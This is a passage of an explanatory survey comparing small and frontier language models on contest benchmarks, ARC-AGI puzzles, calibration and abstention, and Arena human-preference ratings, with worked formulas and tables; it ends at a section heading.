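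The two HMMT contests allow a better comparison, because the four older models came out before November 2025 and can't have trained on that month's contest. Three of them scored 5 to 11 points higher in November than in February, which suggests that the November problems were easier. Qwen3.5-4B gained less than 3 points and Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing. Their training data may have contained more of the February problems, which would have raised their February scores. But each contest has only about 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points, and these differences are at most weak evidence of that.

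### A specialist with three billion parameters

A small model can do far better on such contests if its developer trains it for little else. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Sina Weibo built from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an older programming model, and trained mainly on problems whose answers a program can check.

In the first stage, stronger teacher models wrote several solutions to each problem, and filters removed those with wrong answers. The model trained on these solutions for five passes, then for two more on long solutions to hard problems that the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three quarters of the time. For each subject, Xu and colleagues kept the training checkpoint that found the most valid solutions over several attempts, then merged these checkpoints into one model. They wanted the model to have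 many ways of solving a problem before reinforcement learning selected among them.

Reinforcement learning covered mathematics, then programming, then science. The model attempted each problem several times, and the share of correct attempts, p, determined how much weight the problem received:

w = exp(−γ · D(p, 0.5))

D measures how far p is from one half, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. This weighting concentrates training on problems that the model solves about half the time, because it has no successes to reinforce on problems it always gets wrong and little left to learn from those it always gets right. A later stage gave shorter correct solutions a slightly higher reward. Xu and colleagues then distilled good solutions from all three subjects into a single model and finally trained it to follow instructions.

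| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (school mathematics contest) | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (harder programming contests) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

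In contest mathematics, the model matches one with over 200 times as many parameters. On OJBench it scores 10 points below that model and 20 below Gemini 3 Pro, and on GPQA Diamond it trails even Qwen3.5-4B. It scores 74.5 on IFBench, which suggests that it can still follow unfamiliar instructions after its specialised training. Xu and colleagues did not test long documents, tool use or open conversation.

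The comparison scores come from many reports with different settings. Xu and colleagues list Qwen3.5-4B at 62.0 on LiveCodeBench v6, while Qwen reports 55.8, and they list GPT-OSS-20B at 61.0, while Qwen reports 74.6. VibeThinker-3B would still lead Qwen3.5-4B if scores shifted by this much, but its near tie with DeepSeek V3.2 could become a clear lead or a clear deficit.

Extra computation helps VibeThinker-3B much more with mathematics than with science. In one setup, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem, picks out five key claims in each attempt and tries to refute them. The attempts then vote on the answer, each weighted by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim cuts an attempt's weight to about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This removes half the remaining errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of those on GPQA Diamond, which fits Li's finding that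 thinking does little for factual recall.

The most relevant evidence about new problems comes from eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, shortly before the report appeared. VibeThinker-3B passed on 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attempts cover only 32 problems, with four tries each, so failing one more problem on every try would lower a score by four. The order of the leading models therefore means little, but a 3-billion-parameter model can evidently solve nearly all new problems of this kind.

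Four of its five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts. Most likely, all eight models failed the same problem every time. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved everything in that contest. New LeetCode problems usually combine standard techniques, and the rare problem that doesn't may distinguish between models much better than the average score does.

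Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They separate reusable procedures from stored facts, much as Li does, and add that the procedures needed for checkable reasoning, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, fit into few parameters. But GPQA Diamond supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because Qwen3.5-4B scores 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B and is only slightly larger. Part of VibeThinker-3B's deficit must therefore come from its training or from the older model it started from.

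Results from the series also suggest that the choice of training data matters. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) attributes the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor's weaker performance in programming to a base model trained mostly on mathematics. The successor started from a base model trained on code, and it competes with large models in both mathematics and programming. It also has twice as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new base contributed.

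### Learning a new rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI is a series of tests intended to make every task new. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the organisation ARC Prize now runs the tests and annual competitions. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, such as "remove everything except the largest object", and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a grid has at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts at the output. Every cell must be right. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which people without any training could solve all the tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

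Some very small systems do surprisingly well on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has 7 million parameters and applies the same network repeatedly to improve a draft answer. Her paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched the model's ARC-AGI-1 result with a small transformer that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger transformer that took about four hours to train and test. NVARC, a team at NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 by fine-tuning a model with about 4 billion parameters.

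| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant, one model | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| Cognizant, eight models together | 600 million | 80% | 22% |
| NVARC | about 4 billion | – | 24% |

NVARC's score is for hidden tasks, while the others are for public tasks, which developers can more easily tune their systems to, even unintentionally.

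All of these systems were trained on the puzzle format before the test. Cognizant trained its model only on ARC data, including the test tasks' example pairs but not the answers it had to predict. The model's vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for structure, and each cell is labelled with its row and column. Cognizant knew in advance that recolouring, rotating, reflecting or enlarging the grids leaves a puzzle's rule intact, and taught the model this by making those changes to the training grids. Vakde, whose model was also trained on the test tasks' example pairs, writes that the public training tasks contain every concept needed for the evaluation tasks.

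*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for the simplest rule consistent with the examples, using hand-coded concepts such as movement and counting. It solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, more than the Tiny Recursive Model does, in about 30 seconds of processor time each. A score of that size therefore doesn't need learned parameters if a person supplies the right concepts.

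One can reply that adapting to new rules is what generalising means. Every task has a different rule, so even a model that has practised similar tasks has to find the new rule from a handful of examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, it shouldn't matter whether a system adapts by writing out its reasoning or by adjusting its parameters.

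The reply is right about the rules, and the results are good evidence that learning a new rule within a known format doesn't take billions of parameters. But the definition refers to any skill, and these systems can learn only rules about coloured grids. Their ability is narrow even there. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its tasks usually combine two or more rules. If Cognizant's model found each rule 76% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 58% of tasks with two rules. It actually solves 17%, about what it would solve if every task had six or seven rules. Some of the drop is because the designers also removed puzzles that brute-force search can solve, but combining rules seems to be much harder for the model than finding them one at a time.

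### Frontier scores on ARC-AGI

NVARC's 24% was a strong result for its cost, $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize, but systems built on frontier models have since scored far higher. In February 2026, Land (2026) reported 72.9% on hidden tasks at $38.99 per task in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. By mid-2026, *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) listed 95.1% at $8.71 per task for an Imbue system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported 87.8% at $3.98 for its own method. It evaluates on public tasks, which it says the models may have seen in training.

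The 2026 competition still limits what participants can run. Systems get twelve hours on four graphics cards for all 240 hidden tasks, with no internet access. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid under these conditions. Case and Danger combined their program with NVARC and reached 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard, so the two must solve partly different tasks. ARC Prize plans to announce the final results on December 4.

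In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. With a harness that also preserves its internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, it scores 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning.

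The parameters are the same in both cases, so a score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on whether a model can retain what it has worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small model that loses track of its notes could fail these games even if it can infer each rule.

No comparable result has appeared for a model with a few billion parameters. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes to three open systems, one running Qwen 3.6 27B and two running Gemma 4 31B. The winning team, Tufa Labs, credited its gains to image input and better base models, and found that hand-made tools lowered the model's performance. A smaller, faster model could have taken more turns in the available time, so the teams' choice of larger models suggests that they expected size to help more than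 extra turns.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a later competition entry that improves how a Qwen3.8 model perceives the board. The entry scored 16.5 on hidden games, running on a single graphics card. The paper warns against comparing this score directly with those of frontier models, which run in data centres without the competition's limits. The gap between its score and Astra's is still large, and the model probably accounts for some of it.

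### Generality or coverage

A larger model may do better on unfamiliar problems because it is better at dealing with novelty, or because it has learned so much that fewer problems are new to it. Suppose a share c of the problems in a test resemble something in a model's training. If it solves those with accuracy a and the rest with accuracy b, its score is

score = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems that are familiar from its training and 20% of those that are new to it. If the share of test problems that are familiar rises from 50% to 80%, its score rises from 57.5% to 80%, even though it is no better at new problems. A model can therefore score higher either by covering more kinds of problems or by generalizing better to new ones. Larger Gemma 4 models score much higher than smaller ones on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and either change could explain the difference.

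Much of the evidence on small models suggests that their ability to generalize depends more on what their training data covers than on their size. VibeThinker-3B rivals very large models on the kinds of problems it trained on heavily, and transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learn new grid rules after training on many others. In both cases, developers used training to make unfamiliar kinds of problems familiar, without adding parameters. If generality came mainly from size, these models should have failed on new contest problems and new rules regardless of training.

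The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain by training coverage alone, because the benchmark's hidden games are hard to memorise. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, and nobody outside the company can check. But no small model has shown anything like Astra's ability to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. Coverage is the better-supported explanation for the gap on contest problems and grid puzzles, but it is still unclear whether it explains the gap on wholly new types of task.

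An experiment could settle much of this by controlling which kinds of problems the models have seen. Researchers would invent 1,000 families of puzzles, each with its own format and rules, and set 100 of them aside. They would pre-train models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters on the same text, then train one copy of each on 100 of the remaining families and another on all 900. Training would continue until every model solved new puzzles from the families it trained on equally well. The researchers would then count how many examples each model needed before it could solve puzzles from the 100 families set aside.

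If the larger models needed fewer examples than the smaller ones after training on the same families, size would add generality of its own, but not if they all needed equally many. The 1-billion-parameter model might also keep up after training on 100 families but be unable to master 900. Size would then matter because it lets a model master more families, and a developer could get around the limit by training several small specialists, provided there was a way to choose the right one for each new problem.

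## Knowing what it does not know

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it with little confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Its confidence may be a number it writes next to the answer or the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, and the two can differ widely.

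The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its number of answers nₘ:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
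|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 15 points | 3 points |

The ECE is 14 points, or 0.14, and the model is overconfident in every group.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence shows which answers to trust. This model gets 59 answers right, so it could reduce its ECE to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 59%. Researchers therefore also measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

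Abstention, or declining to answer, is separate from calibration. A calibrated model may still answer questions on which it has only 10% confidence, and a badly calibrated one can avoid errors by declining nearly every question.

### Early evidence that size helps

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with size in almost all cases, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made even the largest model much worse calibrated.

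They then had each model answer open questions and judge whether its own answers were true. Answers a model rated as probably true were more accurate than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. The larger models did better even though their own answers were harder to judge, since models of every size found smaller models' answers easier to judge.

In a third experiment, the models learned to predict from a question alone whether they would get it right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the models on how many were correct. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school arithmetic problems. Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised the arithmetic score to 0.75, although the training still contained no problems from that test. Larger models were generally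 better at applying the skill to new tasks.

As with any comparison across model sizes, these results apply to the training recipe used. Each model was trained on 850 billion tokens, a fraction of what small models train on today.

### What post-training does to confidence

Pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model gave its most likely answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training pushes them down. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) makes this argument and reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

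The damage to calibration may be superficial. Kadavath and colleagues tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward. These models looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. The models evidently still ranked answers that were likely to be correct above unlikely ones, and only their probabilities were too extreme.

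Larger models are also overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports this from experiments on six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

A model's measured calibration also depends on how researchers extract its confidence. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on judging factual claims. Replacing raw likelihoods with a score that contrasts likelihoods roughly halved the calibration error (ECE), from 0.29 to 0.14. The models remained mediocre at separating true claims from false ones, with AUROC rising only from 0.63 to 0.69.

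### Correct, wrong and declined answers

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures abstention as well as factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The model has no tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. If c, p, w and a are the percentages of responses in these four groups, then

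index = c − w

hallucination rate = w / (p + w + a)

A hallucination here is a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, rather than among all answers, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined.

Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.5-4B gets 12.8% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 80%, meaning that it answers wrongly, rather than declining, on 80% of the questions it doesn't get right. It therefore answers about 70% of all questions wrongly (80% of 87.2%). Its index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 12.8 − 69.8, or −57. If it had declined every question it got wrong, its index would have been +12.8.

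A model could close most of that 70-point difference without any self-knowledge by declining every question, which would give it a score of 0. When the test came out in 2025, such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 tested.

The table compares small and frontier models on the original questions. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the two columns before them, as are the indexes for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.

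| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 12.7% | 84% | 73% | −61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.8% | 80% | 70% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.7% | 82% | 70% | −56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |

Qwen3.5-9B answers slightly more questions correctly than Qwen3.5-4B, but its index is only one point higher because it declines slightly less often. Claude 4.5 Haiku gets barely more questions right than Qwen3.5-9B and scores 50 points higher on the index. It may be able to answer more than the 16% it got right, since a model that declines often also declines some questions it could have answered. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, so the result doesn't show that a model with 9 billion parameters could decline as often and still answer as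 many questions correctly.

When they don't give a correct answer, GPT-5 and the small Qwen models guess wrongly about equally often, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview does so more often. The figures for Gemini come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Frequent guessing is therefore not limited to small models. Small models give more wrong answers than frontier models mainly because they know fewer right ones.

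Some newer frontier models are much better at declining to answer. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more correctly, 68%, but its index is only 46, so it must answer about 22% wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the older questions was 17% in spring 2026.

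### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of training. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and many of them appear only once in the pre-training data. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts must be at least about the share that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds for any learning method, so adding parameters doesn't remove it.

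Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but a developer who optimises for scores on the usual tests will train it to guess instead. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting ignorance.

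They propose adding a penalty and stating it in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, answering is better than declining if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, as on AA-Omniscience, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests of mathematics, programming and science, because separate hallucination tests have too little influence on what developers optimise.

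This explanation fits the similar hallucination rates of GPT-5 and the small Qwen models, whose developers face the same incentives. It is mostly theoretical, though, and doesn't show how much a small model would improve under a different reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues tested exactly that on Qwen2.5-7B. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), they had the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then write a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

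R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average by stating a confidence of 30%, but loses 0.4 on average by claiming certainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give an average reward of 0.3 either way. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing, so the model does better on average by making an honest attempt that has any chance of being right.

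Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to guess. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | ECE, unfamiliar tests |
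|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The first row shows that a pre-trained model can write poorly calibrated confidence numbers, even if pre-training tends to calibrate its token probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning then removed what little information those numbers contained. The trained model had 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming complete certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only because more of its confident answers were right. On unfamiliar tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

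The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, though accuracy fell by about one point. On unfamiliar tests, calibration error was 0.21, less than half the error with ordinary reinforcement learning, and AUROC rose to 0.68. But that error is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the calibrated model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

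Training on mathematics problems instead gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other tests. In one variant, the model first learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the ECE on other tests to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew. Improving calibration can therefore weaken other abilities, though the version without these examples avoided most of the loss.

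### Does self-assessment need more parameters?

All of these experiments used a single model size. They show that 7 billion parameters are enough for much better calibration, but not whether a larger model would learn more from the same training.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, points out that a small model may recognize its limits more easily. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to judge whether that is enough to answer. This applies to subjects a model has learned nothing about, but Qwen3.5-4B has learned some of the facts in most fields, so it still has to judge each question separately.

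Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, measured this ability at several sizes. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their measure compares how often a model claims to know answers it gets right (the hit rate) with how often it claims to know answers it gets wrong (the false alarm rate):

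d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model's claims carry no information, and a d′ of 1 is moderate. A model can't raise its d′ just by claiming knowledge more often, because that raises both rates.

Park and colleagues trained self-assessment by making many copies of a model, changing each copy's parameters slightly at random, and moving the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored highest. A copy earned two points for a right answer it marked as known, one point for any answer it marked as unknown, and nothing for a wrong answer it marked as known.

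| Model | d′ before training | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | – |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | – |

Before training, the larger Qwen models were better at recognizing which questions they could answer correctly, as Kadavath and colleagues would have predicted. After training, the difference disappeared, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter model came close to GPT 5.2. The published rates imply that GPT 5.2 claimed to know 95% of the answers it got right and 77% of those it got wrong, compared with 71% and 31% for the trained Qwen2.5 3B. The two models were about equally good at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but GPT 5.2 claimed to know the answer far more often.

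The models might only have learned which questions look difficult. To check this, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts before the self-assessment training, which used only real trivia. The model also became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages. It depended on changes to a small share of the parameters, which suggests that the skill requires few of them.

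The comparison with frontier models is less reliable, because they had no such training and might also improve with it. They also got only 7 to 15% of the questions wrong. If the answer key is wrong on some of those, a model could lose points for correctly claiming to know the answer. The evidence therefore shows that a small model can judge what it knows moderately well, but not that it can match a large model given the same training.

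Moderate self-assessment would not help Qwen3.5-4B much on AA-Omniscience, because it knows so few of the answers. Suppose its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for the 12.8% of questions it can answer and one for the rest, with a d′ of 1. If it followed its best strategy, answering only when it is more likely right than wrong, it would answer 1.7% of the questions and score about +0.3, barely above the 0 it would get by always declining. With a d′ of 2 it would score about 4.4, still far below the 12.8 it would get by answering every question it knows and declining the rest. Better training could easily stop the model from making most of its false claims. But getting it to share what it knows without guessing would take much finer self-assessment than Park and colleagues achieved, and that might depend on size.

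Abstaining does not add knowledge, and Li found that newer training recipes have hardly added any at a fixed size. But a model that can search can look up a missing fact once it recognises the gap, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit such work. An unnecessary search only takes time, so excess caution does less harm than overconfidence, which can lead the model to skip a search it needs. Among the trivia questions that Qwen2.5 3B claimed it could answer, it got 54% wrong before training and still got 30% wrong afterwards.

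## Human preference rankings

Many requests to a chat assistant have no single correct answer, so no program can grade the answer. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, measures how well models handle such requests by asking people which answer they prefer. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes before seeing the models' names.

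### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things from comparisons in pairs. It gives each model one number and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on A's lead, d:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 400 points gives the higher-rated model odds of ten to one. Arena chooses the ratings that make its collected votes most probable, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that have never been paired. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

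Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* lists April 2026 Arena ratings of 1452 for Gemma 4 31B and 1365 for Gemma 3 27B. With an 87-point lead, the newer model should win about 62% of votes against the older one, leaving ties aside (1/(1 + 10^(−87/400)) ≈ 0.62).

### Small models against the leaders

On November 22, 2026, the overall text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B ranked 294th with 1,305. With a gap of 222 points, people should prefer Gemini's answer to Granite's 78% of the time.

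Other small models rank close to it. Molmo 2 8B is 271st, Gemma 3n E4B 276th, Gemma 3 4B 295th and Granite 4.2 3B 305th.

Data on small models are limited. In spring 2026, Gemma 3 4B's rating was based on about 2,600 votes and had a margin of error of ±12 points. Google DeepMind gives no rating for Gemma 4 E4B or E2B, and Arena does not seem to have rated Qwen3.5-4B or Qwen3.5-9B. Of the models that Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists as added to the text ranking between May and October, only three are known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all three are Granite models. The ranking may therefore omit the strongest small models of 2026, and the true gap may be smaller than 222 points.

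Arena also calculates ratings for separate categories of prompt:

| Category | Leader | Leader's rating | Granite 4.1 8B | Gap | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,549 | 1,352 | 197 | 76% |
| All text | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |
| Creative writing | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,525 | 1,266 | 259 | 82% |

Granite's gap is widest in creative writing, but that isn't true of small models in general. Granite 4.2 3B ranks 261st in software and 335th in creative writing, while Gemma 3 4B ranks 315th in software and 282nd in creative writing. The two have similar parameter counts, so the difference probably comes from what IBM and Google trained them for.

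Hard prompts don't affect all small models alike. In 2024, Arena used Llama 3 70B to identify hard prompts among more than a million by checking them against seven criteria, such as specificity and domain knowledge. People's votes still decided the ranking. Llama 3 8B, which had ranked near the original GPT-4 on English prompts, dropped sharply on the hard ones, but Microsoft's small Phi-3 model rose.

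Most Arena votes used to compare two models' answers at the start of a conversation. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and it began counting those votes in May. These comparisons follow earlier turns, and their prompts are longer and harder, with more programming and more instructions. The overall ranking should therefore now better reflect the trouble models have with instructions from earlier turns. Arena also had to correct for two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

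Narrower categories have too few votes to rate models precisely. One of the smaller rankings in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 59,858 votes for 181 models, and the ratings of its leading models were uncertain by 18 to 45 points either way. For less common languages, researchers may have to collect votes themselves. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes an arena for Basque in which about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in two weeks. Researchers could also use a project of that size to rate the small models that LMArena has left out.

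### Why votes can understate a gap

Gemma 4 31B should win only 62% of votes against Gemma 3 27B, but on the retail tasks of τ²-bench it scores 86.4% and the older model 6.6%. On the AIME 2026 mathematics contest the scores are 89.2% and 20.8%. Voters see a much smaller difference, in part because many of their prompts are easy. Suppose both models answer 70% of prompts equally well, so that votes on those split evenly, and the newer model wins 90% of votes on the rest. Its overall share is

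0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

which is exactly what the 87-point lead predicts. Easy prompts also limit how large a lead can get. If half of all prompts are too easy to separate two models, even a model that wins every vote on the other half gets only 75% overall, or a lead of 191 points.

Voters can also miss errors. A voter who doesn't check the facts may prefer a fluent answer with a wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model does in long tasks with real consequences. Both points are reasons to expect votes to overrate small models, which know fewer facts and fail sooner on long tasks.

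Length and formatting win votes as well, and a small model can learn both cheaply. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, introduced style control to separate them from content. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = a·d + β₁·length + β₂·headers + β₃·bold + β₄·lists

Here d is still A's lead in rating, a is a constant (ln 10 / 400), and each of the other terms is the difference between A's answer and B's in that feature. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, β₁ accounts for the effect and the ratings no longer include it. On hard prompts, this adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

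Style control can overcorrect. As Arena acknowledges, the analysis is observational, and something else, such as working through a reasoning problem step by step, may make an answer both longer and better. If frontier models write longer answers because they explain more, style control will count part of a real advantage as style.

### Private testing and unequal data

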